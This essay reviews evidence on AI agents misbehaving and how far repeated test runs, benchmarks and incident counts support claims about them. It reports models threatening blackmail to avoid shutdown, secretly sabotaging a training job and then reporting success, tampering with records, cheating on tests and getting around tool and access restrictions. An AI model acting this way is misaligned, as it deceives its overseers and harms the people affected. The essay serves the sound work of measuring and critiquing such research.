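In 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it calls agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent pursues an aim of its own against its user's instructions. In the best-known scenario, set in a simulated company, the model reads internal emails suggesting that the company will shut it down and others revealing that an executive is having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to expose the affair.

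The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct "in as many as 96% of tested scenarios". The percentage is a share of repeated runs of one story, although the wording suggests a share of different situations.

A rate that high is good evidence of a stable response to the story, even from a fairly short series. If a model blackmails the executive in 24 of 25 runs, the 95% lower bound on p(x) is 82%, and 96 of 100 runs would raise it to 91%. Further runs would still sample only one input in the two-level model of inputs and runs, so they would not show whether the model also blackmails people in another company, over another secret, or when it has an honest way to reach its goal.

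The failure was systematic, since misconduct was most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its assigned goals. Anthropic also found harmful actions in scenarios about corporate espionage and murder, and in models from several developers, so the problem was not limited to Claude. But testing more models on the same scenario does not show how they behave in other situations, and models trained on similar text may share a tendency to misbehave in that scenario.

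The plot was also extreme, and Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that the study's supplementary materials include an admission of this. The plot closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model.

Anthropic now says it has fully removed the blackmail behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. It believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) more cautiously report substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Their wording is easier to defend because runs without failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate.

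Retesting with a new story is also better than reusing a published one, because models may have been trained to pass the published one, just as carmakers tuned their cars to Euro NCAP's published tests. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or has only taught them to game the alignment benchmarks.

### New stories, twenty runs each

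Lynch and colleagues searched for situations in which current models misbehave, using an automated auditor that simulates the agent's surroundings. They ran each chosen scenario 20 times per model and had a judge model classify the transcripts.

In one scenario, an AI company is about to run training that removes a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent running the job has objected, and the project lead has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues describe at length, it replaced a data file with zeros, which made the training ineffective, then reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked directly. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did so in 200 runs combined.

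If a model acts covertly in 11 of 20 runs, the 95% interval for its rate of covert action is 34% to 74%. A model that never does so in 20 runs could still have a rate of up to 14%. Lynch and colleagues conclude that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs in a model but are too few to rank models by how often it occurs.

In a second scenario, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to help hide a payment he made to himself. GPT-5.5 tampered with the records in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 8. If their true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time. But DeepSeek V4 tampered in all 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none, a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain.

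Even the larger gap applies only to this scenario. Lynch and colleagues refined the scenario mostly by testing versions of it on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and they warn that a low rate may only mean they did not find the version most likely to make a particular model misbehave.

They also checked whether the models seemed to recognise the sabotage scenario as a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility in 12 of its 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the job in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These counts are far too small to show whether the suspicion made any difference. More runs would make the comparison more precise, but they would not show how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

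### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp*, from the UK AI Security Institute, is the fullest critique of this kind of research. It concerns scheming, which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals.

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers taught apes to use signs and became convinced that the animals were mastering language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. When Terrace counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

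Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming. They argue that it relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has weak theoretical grounding, and describes results in language that attributes beliefs and intentions to models.

With an anecdote, nobody knows how many unremarkable cases went unrecorded. Suppose an ape produces 10,000 random pairs of signs, and one in a thousand happens to suit the scene. Observers who record only the impressive pairs will collect about ten apparent inventions.

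An anecdote can also lose details as people retell it. The report that accompanied GPT-4 described how the model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) and claimed to be blind. Later accounts often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had operated the web browser for the model. OpenAI did not publish the prompts and transcript, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

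Summerfield and colleagues object to using perfect behaviour as the control when judging models, because chance variation in a model's answers will produce some lapses even if the model has no hidden aim. One study reported that models cheat at chess by hacking the game. The critics accept this for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which may simply be bad moves.

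Some experiments make a model choose between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down. A proposed control is to instruct the model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. If the model wavers as much over the desserts as over the shutdown, the wavering is poor evidence of a drive for self-preservation.

Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that many papers in the field avoid some of these faults, and they do not argue that scheming is unlikely in future models.

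### What one documented case can prove

Researchers who publish a single case can reasonably say that they are not claiming to know how often the behaviour occurs. In one of the studies that Summerfield and colleagues criticise, a model managing a share portfolio traded on an insider tip and then hid the reason from its manager. The study states that one example cannot show how likely the behaviour is in practice and should count as an "existence proof".

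That reasoning is sound. One genuine case, even without a control group or a second run, proves that p(x) is above zero for the input that produced it and refutes any assurance that the model never behaves this way. In the same way, a single stop would have refuted the claim that the Tesla in Austin always drives past a school bus.

However, the strength of such a proof depends on how well it is recorded. Lynch and colleagues published all 240 transcripts from the sabotage scenario, so a sceptic can check what the auditor told the model before it interfered, but nobody can check the TaskRabbit story in this way.

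A paper's title may also claim more than a transcript can prove. A transcript can show that a model made a trade and gave a false account of it. To call this scheming, researchers need comparisons that rule out simpler explanations, such as that the model was playing a role set by the prompt.

Showing that a failure can happen also gives little evidence of how often it happens. Enough attempts will turn up even a very rare failure, as in the competition whose entrants hijacked all 13 models, and its transcript will look no different from that of a common one.

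### Experiments that change one thing

Several studies from 2026 include the kind of comparison the critics asked for. In one, Lynch and colleagues tested models that act as judges. They gave each judge transcripts in which another model had refused an order from its operator, and asked whether that model had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version of the prompt, they added that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models out of such behaviour. In another, they attached the same consequence to the label "compliant".

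Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls under the first version and in 16.7% under the second. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, so the stated consequence must have caused most of the errors.

Each percentage comes from 90 calls on only 18 transcripts, or five calls per transcript if the researchers divided them evenly. At an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the 90 calls would carry about as much information as 30 independent ones, which is still plenty to confirm a drop of 69 percentage points. The transcripts cover a narrow range of situations, because every one shows Claude Sonnet 4.6 refusing to help with either mass surveillance or experiments meant to distress AI models. Lynch and colleagues chose these subjects because Claude models tend to treat them as morally important, and they warn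 against using the results to rank developers.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, defined here as cheating on a task to pass an automated check. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, which makes chance an implausible explanation. But all the agents were copies of six models, so the figure counts runs, not independent systems.

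A control can also change what a result means. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which GPT-6 Astra plays chess against a strong program. The model was told that the test measured its own ability, yet it secretly used a chess engine in 20 of 20 runs. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five runs.

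If the definition had made no difference, the chance of this exact split would be one in 53,130. Five clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%, so the definition clearly helps but may not eliminate the problem. The result also weakens the original accusation, since a model trained to use tools could reasonably have counted tools as part of its ability. The twenty identical runs did not reveal this because they all contained the same ambiguity.

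Clear rules do not always prevent cheating. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

The study has 1,518 runs, which works out at one for each combination of model, task and prompt. This design suits an average over many models and tasks, but it gives weak evidence for another of Kouremetis's findings, that warnings increased cheating in four models. Each model has only 23 runs per prompt, so a model with a 10% chance of cheating on every run, whatever the prompt, would still have a 40% chance of cheating more often under the second of two prompts.

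### Cheating rates over 25 scenarios

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tasks form 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each scenario variant five times.

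A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, but that would be a fifth of one scenario. This mistake resembles the one about blackmail in 96% of scenarios, and it obscures how many scenarios the model cheated in, which matters most for a ranking. Each scenario contributes at most four percentage points, so dividing a score by four gives the number of scenarios that would produce it if the model cheated in every run of them.

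| Model | Cheating score | Equivalent in scenarios with constant cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 15.7 |

The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 is 3.3 points, less than a single scenario can contribute. If Fable's cheating is concentrated in one scenario, replacing that scenario could eliminate the gap. The gap between Astra and Grok 4.7 is much more robust, because it requires their rates to differ in at least 13 of the 25 scenarios.

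Running each scenario more times does not make up for testing too few scenarios. Suppose a model always cheats in 4% of scenarios of this kind and never in the rest. If it is tested on 25 scenarios drawn at random, there is a 36% chance that the measured cheating rate will be zero and a 26% chance that it will be 8% or more, whether each scenario is run five times or five thousand.

The effective number of scenarios may be lower than 25. Two scenarios in the same environment probably share tools, files and opportunities to cheat, so a model that cheats in one may cheat in the other for the same reason. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. This interval is wide enough to make the model's place among the best uncertain, even if the scenarios resemble a customer's own work.

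Gray Swan writes the scenarios and keeps them private, which stops developers from training on them but also prevents customers from judging how closely they resemble their own uses. Task difficulty may also matter. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a separate test of agents that use tools, found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. The top scores on Gray Swan's tracker are therefore stronger evidence of good behaviour in these 25 scenarios than in longer or harder jobs.

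### Incidents and the runs around them

Some evidence comes from accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact.

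These incidents prove that the behaviours occur outside fictional companies. Several kinds of incident involve getting around a restriction, which suggests a pattern worth investigating. As with the videos of Waymo's cars, calculating a rate would also require a count of the uneventful runs, which here are those in which Claude had the same opportunity and did not take it.

An earlier investigation shows how hard it is to choose the right total to count failures against. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts.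 That search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth case when it later checked them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, a rate more than 2,500 times lower for nearly the same set of events. The second total includes a huge number of runs in which the model had no comparable opportunity. Even the first total is probably too large, because the relevant runs are those in which a model on a hacking exercise actually had an open connection. One evaluation partner built all the tests in which the four cases occurred, so they may reflect a single faulty set-up more than four separate risks.

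Anthropic also changed one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. This makes it harder to blame the behaviour entirely on the false description. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to conduct a cyberattack. That is a reasonable but unmeasured estimate of q(x), the share of use that such inputs make up.

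Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the total number of runs as well as the number that went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 35%. Because the total is known, the result supports a much stronger claim than a list of nine incidents would, but only about that exercise under those conditions.

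Incident counts also depend on who or what detects the incidents. The UK AISI uses an automated monitor to find cheating in its tests and treats the results as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases. CAISI likewise presents its counts as what its current tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model.

### From test results to ordinary use

The table compares how far the main pieces of evidence support each of the four claims.

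| Evidence | Existence | Repeatability | Breadth | Rate in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail experiments, 2025 | Shown | High for some models in one story | A few high-pressure stories | Not measured |
| Sabotage scenario, 2026 | Shown | 11 of 20 runs covert for one model | One main scenario, with similar cases elsewhere | Not measured |
| Gray Swan's cheating benchmark | Shown | Five repeats of each variant | 25 scenarios in 11 environments | Not measured |
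| UK hacking exercise | Shown | 9 of 43 runs | One exercise, without the usual safeguards | Not measured |
| Website incidents, October 2026 | Shown | Unknown from the incidents alone | Four kinds of action | Needs a count of uneventful runs |

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified public complaints about misbehaving agents. It labels 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 3.4% as severe. These percentages are shares of complaints, not of all agent runs. People rarely post about an agent that did its job, and they are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a small shortcut. Collecting more reports from users will not correct this, so the collection is more useful for finding kinds of failure than for measuring how often they occur.

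A developer can do better by monitoring a known body of use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may produce many per task. If each completion independently had a 0.01% chance of containing such an act, a task with 1,000 completions would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one. If the acts came in bursts, fewer tasks would be affected. A user deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a long job needs the rate per task, which can't be calculated from the rate per completion alone.
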